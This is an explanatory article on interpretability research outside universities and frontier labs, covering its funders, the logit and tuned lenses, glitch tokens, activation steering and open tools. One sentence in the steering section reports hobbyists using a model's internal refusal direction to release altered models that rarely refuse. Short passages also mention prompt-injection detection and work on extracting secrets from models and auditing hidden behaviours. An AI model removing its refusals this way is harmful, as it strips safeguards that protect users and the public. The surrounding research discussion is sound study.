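# Interpretability research by startups, hobbyists and tool vendors

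## Who does interpretability outside universities and the largest AI companies

Interpretability is the study of how a trained AI model's internals or inputs lead to its outputs. To build a language model, engineers set up a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (its weights), and a training procedure changes the numbers until the outputs are good. Because nobody writes the rules the model uses to pick its next word, the finished model comes without a description of how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that tries to produce one by reverse-engineering the computations inside the model.

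A good deal of interpretability research happens outside universities and the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It is done by hobbyists, grant-funded researchers, small nonprofits, startups, and firms that sell explanation software to businesses. Their claims often reach the public before any formal review, and they use their own vocabulary.

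### One sentence in a small language model

Suppose a researcher gives Pythia-70M the unfinished French sentence "Le chat dort sur le" ("The cat sleeps on the"). Pythia-70M is a language model with about 70 million weights, the smallest of the seven examined in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). It outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A model that predicts French well would give a high probability to "canapé" (sofa) or "lit" (bed).

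The model first turns each token into a list of 512 numbers. The list passes through six layers, and each layer adds something to it. One part of a layer, attention, moves information from earlier words to later ones, so that the position of the final "le" comes to hold information about cats and sleeping. The other part works on each position separately and consists of neurons, 2,048 of them per layer. A neuron takes in the list x at its position and computes a single number:

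a = σ(w · x + b)

Here w and b are weights, and σ is a function that lets large positive sums through and shrinks negative ones to nearly zero. The number a is the neuron's activation, though researchers also use "activations" for the whole list of numbers a layer produces. The neuron then adds a · v to the list, where v is a fixed direction learned in training. If v points towards French nouns, a high activation makes "canapé" more probable.

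A neuron can be described by which inputs activate it and by what it adds to the output when they do, and the two descriptions can differ a good deal. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the output towards "John" in two unrelated settings, a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic label, which a language model wrote from examples that activate the neuron, did not mention John.

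A feature is a property of the input that the model seems to represent internally, such as "this text is French". Gurnee and colleagues note that the field has no agreed definition, so they define a feature as a property that most people would recognise. In the Pythia models, they found one neuron that responds to French text and, as far as they could tell, nothing else, and another that responds to six unrelated short phrases. Researchers call neurons like the second polysemantic. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

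The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Take a network with two neurons and three features: French, cats and cars. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two. When a text is French and has nothing to do with cats or cars, the reading is 1 along the French direction and −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, along each of the others. The error is negative, so a function like σ can mostly remove it. When French and cats occur together, the two directions partly cancel and each reads only 0.5. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features seldom occur together, and it makes a single neuron take part in several of them. Many researchers responded by training sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite the activations as a few active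 features out of many. Whether superposition explains as much as people thought has been in dispute since November 2026, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was the wrong explanation for the early image model that had done most to persuade the field.

A researcher can test whether Pythia-70M represents the feature "this text is French" by running sentences in several languages through the model, recording the activations at one layer, and training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the language from those activations. Gurnee and colleagues limited each probe to a small number of neurons, k, so that with k = 1 the probe picks out the single most informative neuron. They probed for more than 100 features in models with up to 6.9 billion weights.

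A neuron that fires on most French sentences may not be specific to French. Suppose it fires on 90 of 100 French sentences and 90 of 100 Italian ones. Its recall for French is 0.9, but its precision is only 0.5, because half of the sentences it fires on are Italian. Either the neuron is polysemantic or the model represents something broader, perhaps Romance languages. The choice of comparison examples also matters. Gurnee and colleagues point out that if the other examples are random words, a probe for politicians may just be detecting people in general.

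A probe also shows only that the activations contain some information. The model may not use it, and researchers can test whether it does by steering. For example, they average the activations over many French sentences, subtract the average over English ones, and add the difference to the model's activations while it processes an English prompt. If the continuation turns French, the direction they added has some influence on the choice of language.

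A claim about a circuit is more ambitious because it names a set of components that together carry out one behaviour. For the cat sentence, the circuit might consist of a part of the attention mechanism that carries the information "French" from "chat" and "dort" to the last position, plus a few neurons there that raise the probability of French nouns. The researcher switches those components off and checks that "canapé" becomes less likely, then switches off others and checks that its probability barely changes. People outside large institutions can do this work if they have patience and a model whose internals they can inspect.

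### The groups and who pays them

Hobbyists mostly fund their own work. In 2020, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist posted a popular method for reading a model's predictions partway through its computation on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a large AI safety readership. Theia Vogel, a programmer, wrote about steering on a personal blog and released a free software library for it. Some hobbyists turn their projects into jobs. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started the website Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 and covered some of the early bills himself. For a while, he ran it as a game in which the public wrote explanations of neurons. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations.

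Other independents live on grants from charities concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $70,000 for Neel Nanda's independent research. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker, paid Bryce Meyer $50,000 in April 2023 for six months of work on open-source interpretability software, according to Longterm Wiki's *6-month salary to build & enhance open-source mechanistic interpretability tooling*.

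Trainees can get more regular support from MATS, a nonprofit that pairs newcomers to AI safety, including interpretability, with experienced mentors. For its 12-week programme in summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing and meals. Its *Financial Transparency* lists donations that add up to about $20.9 million in cash for 2025. Coefficient Giving supplied $15.5 million, and Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, supplied another $4.6 million. MATS depends so heavily on this one source that a change of mind there would affect most of the trainees at once. AI companies contribute much smaller amounts in computing credits, such as OpenAI's gift of March 2026, which MATS values at $120,000.

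EleutherAI is one of the oldest nonprofits doing interpretability research. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 as a Discord server for people who wanted to build an open copy of OpenAI's GPT-3. Volunteers did the work in their spare time. The NonProfit Times quoted the group's leaders as saying that cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour week was "unsustainable for most contributors". The group incorporated in early 2023 and now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. Its funding comes from donations and grants, including $2.6 million over four years that Open Philanthropy recommended for interpretability research led by Nora Belrose.

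Transluce, which launched in October 2024, builds tools for examining AI systems and evaluates models in public. Its finances show how hard it is to avoid ties to the frontier labs. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, and none came from the companies themselves. Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, is much smaller. Its fiscal sponsor, according to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use*, is Ashgro, an established charity that receives and administers money on its behalf. Lin lists Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and Anthropic among the site's supporters.

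Startups that study model internals hope to sell what they learn. The best-funded is Goodfire, whose investors include Anthropic. Guide Labs trains language models whose structure is meant to be readable from the start, and Martian sells a service that sends each query to whichever model it predicts will answer best. Venture capital funds all three. Leap Laboratories, another company, has also received charitable funding. Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research* records a $230,000 grant from Open Philanthropy.

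Vendors of explanation software for businesses, such as Fiddler AI and Arthur, belong to an older and largely separate trade. Their customers already use a model and want to understand its decisions. A bank, for example, may want to know why its model rejected a loan application. The standard approach is feature attribution, which scores how much each input, such as income or past defaults, contributed to the decision. The two dominant methods, LIME and SHAP, do not require examining the model's neurons. Customer subscriptions and venture capital fund this work.

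These groups work with one another, and with universities and large AI companies, far more than the list suggests. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, is a fair example. Of its first 25 authors, 13 are from organisations other than universities and large AI companies. Six of those are from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the rest include one each from EleutherAI, Decode Research, Leap Laboratories and MATS. Another seven are at universities, including MIT, Harvard and Northeastern, and five are at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. None of the 25 is from a vendor of explanation software.

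A researcher's current employer is also a poor guide to whom they know, learned from or may work for next. Nanda signed the 2023 paper on sparse probing as "Independent" and the 2025 survey as a Google DeepMind employee. Bilal Chughtai was at Apollo Research for the survey and was writing with Google DeepMind's team by December 2025. Curt Tigges appears as a member of Decode Research in an appeal for computing money and later as a researcher at Goodfire. Researchers leave the largest companies too. Nick Cammarata worked at OpenAI before joining Goodfire, as The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* notes. Outside organizations may also work within a lab. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, Transluce and the evaluation group METR would assess its models and safeguards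 from inside the company.

### Why outsiders can take part

Training a frontier model costs far more than any of these groups could raise, but studying a finished model can be cheap. The main requirement is an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download and inspect. EleutherAI built the Pythia models partly for this purpose, and released them with snapshots saved during training and the order of their training data. At two bytes per weight, Pythia-70M takes up about 140 megabytes and the 6.9-billion-weight version about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a single high-end gaming graphics card. Many experiments on models of this size take minutes or hours, so a person working alone can test an idea in an evening.

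Teaching material is free as well. Callum McDougall's ARENA tutorials teach programmers to build a small language model and then edit its activations. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group interpretability work* describes a $737,000 grant to a group led by Atticus Geiger, partly for open course materials and a mentorship programme. Beginners can also browse activations and explanations on Neuronpedia without running a model.

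Outsiders normally cannot examine the internals of the strongest models, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their leading systems private. Most outside findings therefore concern models that are smaller or somewhat less capable. Outsiders usually have no way to check whether a result on Pythia also holds for a frontier model.

### Peer review, preprints and blogs

Journals and conferences use peer review to check papers before publishing them. The editors send a submission to a few researchers in the same field, usually anonymous, who ask whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the authors compared their method with a simpler one. The authors reply, often with new experiments, and the editors accept or reject the paper. Reviewers rarely rerun anything, and they miss errors, but the process guarantees that somebody with no stake in the result had a chance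 to object and that the authors had to answer.

A preprint is a manuscript that its authors put on a public server, most often arXiv, without waiting for peer review. arXiv's moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like research, but not whether it is correct. A preprint can look exactly like a reviewed paper, which confuses journalists in particular. A forum post goes through even fewer checks, though readers can reply to it. A LessWrong post may get comments as searching as a referee's report or none at all, and its author is free to ignore them.

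On a company blog, the company alone decides what to publish and whether critics can reply there. A post can still have the format of a scholarly paper. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published on Goodfire's website, has an appendix, a reference list and a ready-made citation that names Goodfire as the publisher. It also includes a comparison with random directions, the kind of baseline a referee would ask for. Research published without peer review can therefore include such checks, but readers have to look for them.

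Frontier labs also publish much of their interpretability work in online posts. Anthropic's interpretability team has its own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, where in 2022 it released *Toy Models of Superposition*, the paper that gave the superposition hypothesis its standard form. The team announced there in December 2026 that it was turning towards present-day safety work (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team used LessWrong to explain its own change of strategy, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven co-authors. A lab's post has a famous name and a large staff behind it, but an outsider's may be easier to trust in one respect, because anyone with a decent computer can rerun an experiment on Pythia, while only Anthropic and those it gives access can repeat one on Claude's internals.

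## Findings first posted by hobbyists and independent researchers

Outside researchers helped develop sparse autoencoders, but three simpler findings show more clearly what happens to a claim first posted on a forum. The logit lens reads a model's prediction partway through its computation, glitch tokens make chatbots malfunction, and steering adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behavior. All three first appeared in posts with striking examples and little measurement. Other people, mostly at universities and companies, later worked out how far the findings held.

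### The logit lens

In *interpreting GPT* (2020), nostalgebraist examined GPT-2, a language model whose weights OpenAI had published. The largest GPT-2 keeps a list of 1,600 numbers for each position in the text and passes it through 48 layers. It then multiplies the final list by a matrix to give each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Nostalgebraist applied this last step to the lists from earlier layers and got predictions that made sense.

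The reading at layer l is

p_l = softmax(W_U · LayerNorm(h_l))

Here h_l is the list of numbers at one position after layer l. LayerNorm subtracts the list's average from every entry and divides by the standard deviation, so the overall size of the numbers doesn't matter. Real models also apply a learned rescaling, which the example below leaves out. W_U, the unembedding matrix, has one row for each token. Multiplying a row by the normalized list, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives that token's logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total.

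In a toy model that works with lists of four numbers and can output three words, the rows of W_U are (1, 0, 1, 0) for "canapé", (1, 0, 0, 0) for "lit" and (0, 1, 0, 0) for "chat". Partway through the model's processing of "Le chat dort sur le", the list at the last position is (1, 3, 3, 1). Its average is 2 and its standard deviation is 1, so LayerNorm gives (−1, 1, 1, −1). The logits are 0 for "canapé", −1 for "lit" and 1 for "chat", and the probabilities are about 24%, 9% and 67%. At this depth, the lens shows "chat" as the most likely next word, even though it is already in the sentence. The remaining layers add (4, −2, 2, 0), which changes the list to (5, 1, 5, 1). LayerNorm then gives (1, −1, 1, −1), and the logits become 2, 1 and −1. The probabilities are now 70.5% for "canapé", 26% for "lit" and 3.5% for "chat".

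GPT-2 showed a similar progression. The earliest layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave words of the right general kind, and from about the middle the eventual answer was usually among the top few candidates. After the words "model with 175" in the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the middle layers gave "million" and the last layer gave a comma, though the correct word was "billion". nostalgebraist suggested that the trick works because each layer adds to the list of numbers instead of replacing it, so the numbers tend to keep the same meaning from one layer to the next.

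Readers' comments improved the post. nostalgebraist had noticed that the input token seemed to vanish from the list after a single layer, and had measured this by comparing every layer with the final output. Two commenters, algon33 and Gurkenglas, suggested comparing the layers with the input as well. The new plots, which nostalgebraist added to the post, still showed a jump, but a much smaller one.

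nostalgebraist wrote that the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it", and one of the post's examples illustrates what it misses. In a text that says "when people say plasma" and then begins the same phrase again, GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma" the second time, but the lens shows the word only in the last few layers. The information needed to copy it must have been in the model earlier, in a form that does not look like a prediction.

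### The tuned lens

How well the logit lens works depends heavily on the model. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it failed on GPT-Neo, EleutherAI's early family of open models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found further failures in BLOOM and a small version of Meta's OPT (*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, 2023). In more than half of these two models' layers, the lens's top prediction was often just the input token.

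Even where the lens's predictions looked sensible, they were skewed towards some words. Belrose and colleagues averaged the predictions over many texts and compared them with the averaged final output, using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers of a GPT-Neo model. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ by 0.0068 bits, though the second model is 75 times the size of the first.

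The reason is visible in the arithmetic. A model's real output depends on h_l plus everything the later layers add, and the logit lens sets those additions to zero. If the later layers always add roughly the same amount, leaving it out distorts the reading. Layers can also represent the same feature along different directions. The tuned lens corrects for both problems:

TunedLens_l(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l · h_l + b_l)

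The list b_l stands in for what later layers usually add, and the matrix A_l converts layer l's coding into the last layer's. If a layer of the toy model stored its numbers in reverse order, as (1, 5, 1, 5), the logit lens would rank "chat" first. A matrix that reverses the order restores (5, 1, 5, 1), and "canapé" ranks first again.

Belrose and colleagues trained one correction per layer, leaving the model unchanged. They trained each correction to match the model's own final prediction rather than the true next word, so that training would not push the lens to learn facts about language that the model had not learned. Training a full set took under an hour on a machine with eight data-centre graphics cards. The corrected predictions were closer to the final output in every model they tried.

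Like any probe, a learned correction may rely on patterns the model never uses. To check, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in activation space that most affected the tuned lens, erased them one at a time from the model's activations, and measured how much the output changed. At one layer of Pythia-410M, the rank correlation between a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model was 0.89. They found no direction that had a large effect on the lens but little on the model, though even directions that had almost no effect on the lens had some effect on the model's output.

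The tuned lens uses much of the same information as the model, but neither lens gives a causal explanation. When a lens shows "canapé" at layer 4, a researcher still has to switch components off to find out which neurons or part of the attention mechanism put it there and whether the final answer depends on it, as with any claim about a circuit.

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens could detect prompt injections (malicious text that tells a model to ignore its instructions) from how the model's predictions changed across layers. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks, but an existing method that used only the activations of one middle layer did at least as well on eight of the nine.

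The logit lens is now a standard first step in examining a model's internal workings. Online teaching material from the Bau Lab, a university research group, describes the "anonymous blog post" as the first attempt to interpret the inside of a GPT-like model in this way. Forum authors were still linking to *interpreting GPT* in July 2026. The 2025 and 2026 posts that link to it include work on extracting knowledge that a model has been trained to keep secret and on auditing models with hidden behaviours.

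### Glitch tokens

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found glitch tokens by accident during a two-month project at MATS. They were trying to generate prompts that would make a model produce a chosen output, so they studied its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token as input to the model. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* describes how they grouped the embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each one. They expected these tokens to be typical of their clusters, but kept getting the same few odd strings, such as "TheNitromeFan", "cloneembedreportprint" and "SolidGoldMagikarp".

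Many of these tokens had embeddings unusually close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed, wrongly, that the tokens had the smallest embeddings. Web searches explained little, so they asked ChatGPT about the strings. When they asked it to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT answered "distribute". An older GPT-3 model gave evasive replies, spelled out unrelated words or produced insults.

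Rumbelow and Watkins then asked GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, with the randomness setting at zero. A script discarded the tokens that GPT-3 repeated correctly, which left a few thousand. They gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which narrowed the set to 374. About 241 of those were ordinary word fragments that the model completed, for instance turning "bsite" into "website". They called the other 133 or so "truly weird".

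Rumbelow and Watkins's tentative explanation is that developers build a model's vocabulary before they train the model, often from different text. Byte-pair encoding, the usual method, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. A username that appears thousands of times in a forum's archives can therefore become a single token. If the developers then leave those archives out of the training text, the token almost never appears in training, and its embedding stays close to its random starting values. Rumbelow and Watkins admitted that they had no good argument for why the embeddings of such tokens should gather near the average embedding.

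Outsiders could not study the most famous examples for long. ChatGPT's answer for one token changed within a couple of weeks, and by 14 February 2023 OpenAI appeared to have patched the problem. Open-weight models allowed a steadier test, and *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) examined 24 of them. Land and Bartolo both worked at Cohere, which trains language models.

Land and Bartolo looked for signs of undertraining in the weights themselves. In most models, an input embedding changes only when its token appears in the training text, apart from weight decay, a routine step that shrinks weights slightly as training goes on. If each step shrinks an unused embedding by 0.01%, then after 100,000 steps it has less than 0.005% of its original length. Short embeddings are therefore suspicious. Some models use one table of embeddings for both input and output, and there training pushes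 all the tokens that are never the right answer in much the same direction. For these models, Land and Bartolo averaged the embeddings of tokens known to be unused and measured each token's distance from that average by the angle between them:

distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

where e is the token's embedding, u is the average for unused tokens, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list. This shared drift may also be part of the reason why Rumbelow and Watkins kept finding the odd tokens together.

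Land and Bartolo then took the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary and prompted the model to repeat each token. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. They validated this shortcut on OLMo, a model with public training data, and found that their measures closely tracked how often each token had occurred in training. Testing only the top 2% of OLMo's vocabulary confirmed 175 of the 191 tokens that were confirmed by testing all of it.

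| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba v0.1 | 65,536 | 1,280 | 6 | 0.01% |
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 993 | 14 | 0.03% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.6% |

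Land and Bartolo's counts support the undertraining explanation. GPT-J uses GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on different text, and it has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2. Pythia's vocabulary and training text come from the same data, and the model has very few confirmed tokens. The token that gave the phenomenon its name passed the test in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, although Rumbelow and Watkins had presented the failures as a problem in both GPT-2 and GPT-3.

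The survey also found that some long nonsense tokens in StarCoder2, a model for writing code, came from a single document that illustrated how long a Java variable name can be. Google's Gemma team released a fix for a configuration error after Land and Bartolo reported it.

Estimates of how common glitch tokens are depend on the definition used. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) identified 7,895 across several models by their behaviour, and found that the Llama 2 models it compared had only 1,070 in common, about a third, despite their similar design and shared tokenizer. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies a much broader test, in which a model must repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. By that standard, 22,026 of Llama 3.1 8B's tokens are faulty. That is 17% of its vocabulary, and about 40 times Land and Bartolo's figure for its predecessor.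 Many of these are surely common tokens that the model can use well but cannot spell or count the characters in, so the larger number is a poor measure of undertraining.

Glitch tokens have persisted through several generations of models, and Tang and colleagues cite public reports of them in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. In their own example, a model took "fortawesome", the name of a set of icons, for a game about building forts, but answered correctly when the name had a space in it. Their remedy replaces each faulty token with shorter ones that spell the same text. It repaired 85% of the faulty tokens across ten models and broke none of the working ones. Deleting the merge that creates a faulty token was less effective because working tokens for longer words depend on the same merge. Without "rastructure", for example, the tokenizer can no longer build "Infrastructure".

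*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes ethically concerning groups of words in a small Qwen model that seem to come from too much exposure during training rather than too little.

### Steering by adding a vector

Alexander Turner and several co-authors posted their steering method on a forum in May 2023. In their best-known example, adding a "Love" vector changed GPT-2's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love.

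The vector is GPT-2's activations for "Love" at a chosen layer minus its activations for "Hate" at that layer. It is multiplied by a number that sets the strength, then added at the same layer while GPT-2 processes a new prompt. If each set of activations had only two numbers, with (3, 1) for "Love" and (1, 2) for "Hate", the difference would be (2, −1). At strength 5 it would become (10, −5), and a prompt with activations (2, 4) would go on to the next layer as (12, −1). The method requires no training and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

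Readers started experimenting at once. Turner and his coauthors had reported spending about an hour trying to make a "speak in French" vector, without success. One commenter made one by comparing English sentences with versions that switched into French partway. With this vector, the smallest GPT-2 model produced text that looked French but meant very little, and it wrote no better when given a French prompt and no vector. Another commenter doubted that "Hate" needed to be subtracted from "Love". In a blind comparison, he judged the output from "Love" alone more loving 15 times and the output from "Love" minus "Hate" more loving 12 times. Turner replied that such pairs had worked better in early tests but that he had no experiment to cite.

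Others had already added vectors to activations. *Activation Addition*, the paper that grew out of the post, credits two academic groups, Subramani, Suresh and Peters in 2022 and Hernandez, Li and Andreas in 2023, with learning such vectors by optimisation. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues contributed a way to get one from a pair of prompts. The forum post had also mentioned earlier work, so the complaint that outsiders rediscover old results does not clearly apply here. The paper's later version, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, lists Turner and David Udell as independent researchers, alongside co-authors from the University of Bristol, MATS and Anthropic.

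Theia Vogel's free library soon gave hobbyists a close variant of the method in a few lines of code. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged the difference over many pairs of examples instead of using one pair, and added the average at every position after the user's prompt. Later research found that a model's refusals depend largely on one internal direction, and hobbyists used this finding to release altered models that rarely refuse.

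#### How reliable is it?

Early papers mostly reported the average effect of a steering vector. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual inputs. They applied Rimsky and colleagues' method to two chat models and 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one trait, such as flattering the user. For each question, they subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer that showed the trait, and recorded how this margin changed as they raised the vector's strength from −1.5 to 1.5. The slope of the margin plotted against strength is the question's steerability. If the margin goes from −1 to 2 over that range, the slope is 1. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the trait.

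In several of the 40 sets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions. An average can hide this. If a vector moves six answers out of ten by +2 and the other four by −1, the mean is +0.8, even though the vector fails on 40% of the inputs.

Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues had balanced the data so that the desired answer was A as often as B, yet some vectors worked much better when it was B. Those vectors apparently contained something about the letter as well as the trait. Much the same traits were steerable in both models, so the variation seems to depend more on the behaviour, or the questions about it, than on the model.

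Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried seven ways of wording the prompts used to produce a steering vector. All seven worked on average but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs, and none was clearly best. More usefully, the researchers found that failure can be predicted from the difference vectors from individual pairs of training examples. Steering tends to work when these vectors point in similar directions. When they point in very different directions, the behaviour probably has no single direction to add.

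#### Steering against prompting

Users can also ask for a more cheerful model in the prompt, and Turner's examples did not settle whether steering works better. About 20 months later, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) published a large comparison in *AxBench*. They tried to get two Gemma 2 models to include 500 concepts in their answers. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the question and for fluency, and Wu and colleagues combined the scores with a harmonic mean. An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 3 / (½ + 1 + ½) = 1.5, while a zero on any scale gives zero overall, so a method cannot score well by filling the answer with the concept at the expense of relevance or fluency.

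Prompting averaged 0.894. The best steering method, a new one that Wu and colleagues trained for the purpose, scored 0.543, and the simplest kind of steering vector, the difference between two average activations, scored 0.239. The simple vector was much better at recognising a concept than at producing it. Given a random text that contains the concept and one that does not, it ranks them correctly about 94% of the time, slightly more often than a language model that Wu and colleagues prompted to judge the texts.

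Research in 2026 has narrowed the gap between steering and prompting but not closed it. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that steering can match or beat prompting for broad traits but falls well behind as the instructions become more specific. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that the usual steering methods poorly imitate how a prompt changes a model's activations, partly because they apply the same strength to every token. Their method learns a strength for each token. It compared favourably with prompting on AxBench, though prompting stayed ahead on complicated instructions.

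Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, then measured the side effects of such gains. They tested 23 methods, including prompting and retraining, on the same two Gemma models, and checked for damage to fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities. Every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more overall damage. Across 50 concepts on the smaller model, prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11, both on the scale from 0 to 2. Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept score by 1.31 but lowered relevance by 0.48. The simple difference vector raised the concept score by only 0.31 and lowered relevance by 0.27.

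Unlike prompting, steering lets a user increase the strength gradually, and past the point where a prompt stops having more effect, if the side effects are acceptable. Yang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both used Gemma 2, a 2024 model family, and the larger version tested has 9 billion weights, so the balance may be different in today's strongest models.

### Quick to repeat, slow to measure

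All three findings spread quickly because readers could easily reproduce them the same day. The logit lens needs one extra matrix multiplication at each layer, and nostalgebraist supplied a notebook that ran it in a web browser. Anyone with a ChatGPT account could test "SolidGoldMagikarp" until OpenAI patched the behavior. Computing a steering vector takes two short runs of a model and a subtraction.

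It was much harder to see how often the effect occurred. Repeating the "Love" example shows that the vector works on that prompt, but not which inputs make it backfire. Finding those inputs took tests on 40 datasets. Similarly, counting glitch tokens took tests on 24 models, and finding the logit lens's bias took averaging over large amounts of text. The tuned lens came more than two years after the logit lens, and the first broad studies of glitch tokens and steering vectors came more than a year after the original posts. Until then, people built on each method without knowing how often it failed.

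## Free tools and databases built by outsiders

The logit lens and steering both require access to the numbers inside a running model. Ordinary machine-learning software makes that awkward because most of its users want only the output. Neel Nanda ran into this problem when he left Anthropic's interpretability team and tried independent research, so he wrote a free library called TransformerLens. In its documentation, *Transformer Lens*, he recalls being "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". Researchers can use the library to load a model such as GPT-2, save any of its activations and change them while the model runs. Others built more free tools around it, and much of the field now depends on these tools.

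### The tools and the people who maintain them

In 2025, more than 500 public code repositories relied on TransformerLens, including some from Meta, METR and Apollo Research, according to a commenter on Manifund's *TransformerLens bridge funding*, an appeal for donations. The appeal asked for $10,000 to pay the maintainer, Bryce Meyer, for two months, plus $3,000 for a programmer he was mentoring. Nanda paid for the two months and disclosed that several of his own projects would benefit. When Meyer stepped back, Jonah Larson, a software engineer who had worked with him elsewhere, took over in February 2026. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a version that can load about 9,000 models, up from about 200 in version 2. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, still calls the library a key practical tool.

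People who work with sparse autoencoders mostly need a second library, SAELens, which trains sparse autoencoders and loads ones that others have trained. Joseph Bloom started it, and David Chanin now leads its development. Version 6 was out by January 2026. SAELens and Neuronpedia both belong to Decode Research (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*).

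Neuronpedia started as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, with data and code from OpenAI. Lin closed the labelling game in early 2024 and, with Bloom's guidance, rebuilt the site for researchers. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the first year, according to *Announcing Neuronpedia*. Each feature has a page with a label, the texts that activate it most and the output tokens it promotes. Anthropic had published similar pages for its own features, and Callum McDougall wrote free code that reproduced them. By March 2025, Lin was offering the public more than 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations from 11 models.

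Frontier labs now use Neuronpedia to show their own work. The site's first collaboration with Anthropic, in June 2025, lets anyone type a prompt and get a graph of the features that led to the model's next word. Google DeepMind (2025) put the public demo of Gemma Scope 2, a large set of sparse autoencoders and related tools, on the site. Neuronpedia also hosts releases from OpenAI and Alibaba, and in June 2026 it added more than 36,000 attention heads (the separate units that make up each attention layer) from 37 models.

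Researchers still rely on EleutherAI's Pythia models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for example, used five of them because their training text is public, which made it possible to count how often each token had appeared. EleutherAI's other main contribution is Delphi, a library that labels features automatically. A LessWrong post, *Automating interpretability with agents*, calls Delphi the current standard.

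### How a language model labels a neuron

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total. At 3.6 minutes per neuron, a person would need about 27,500 hours to label them all, nearly 14 years of full-time work. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) showed how GPT-4 could label neurons in GPT-2. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce improved the method and labelled every neuron in the Llama model.

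They first ran Llama on a million chats and a large sample of web text. For each neuron, they kept the excerpts with the highest activations. Neurons in this model can also have negative activations, so they made a separate list of the excerpts with the most negative activations.

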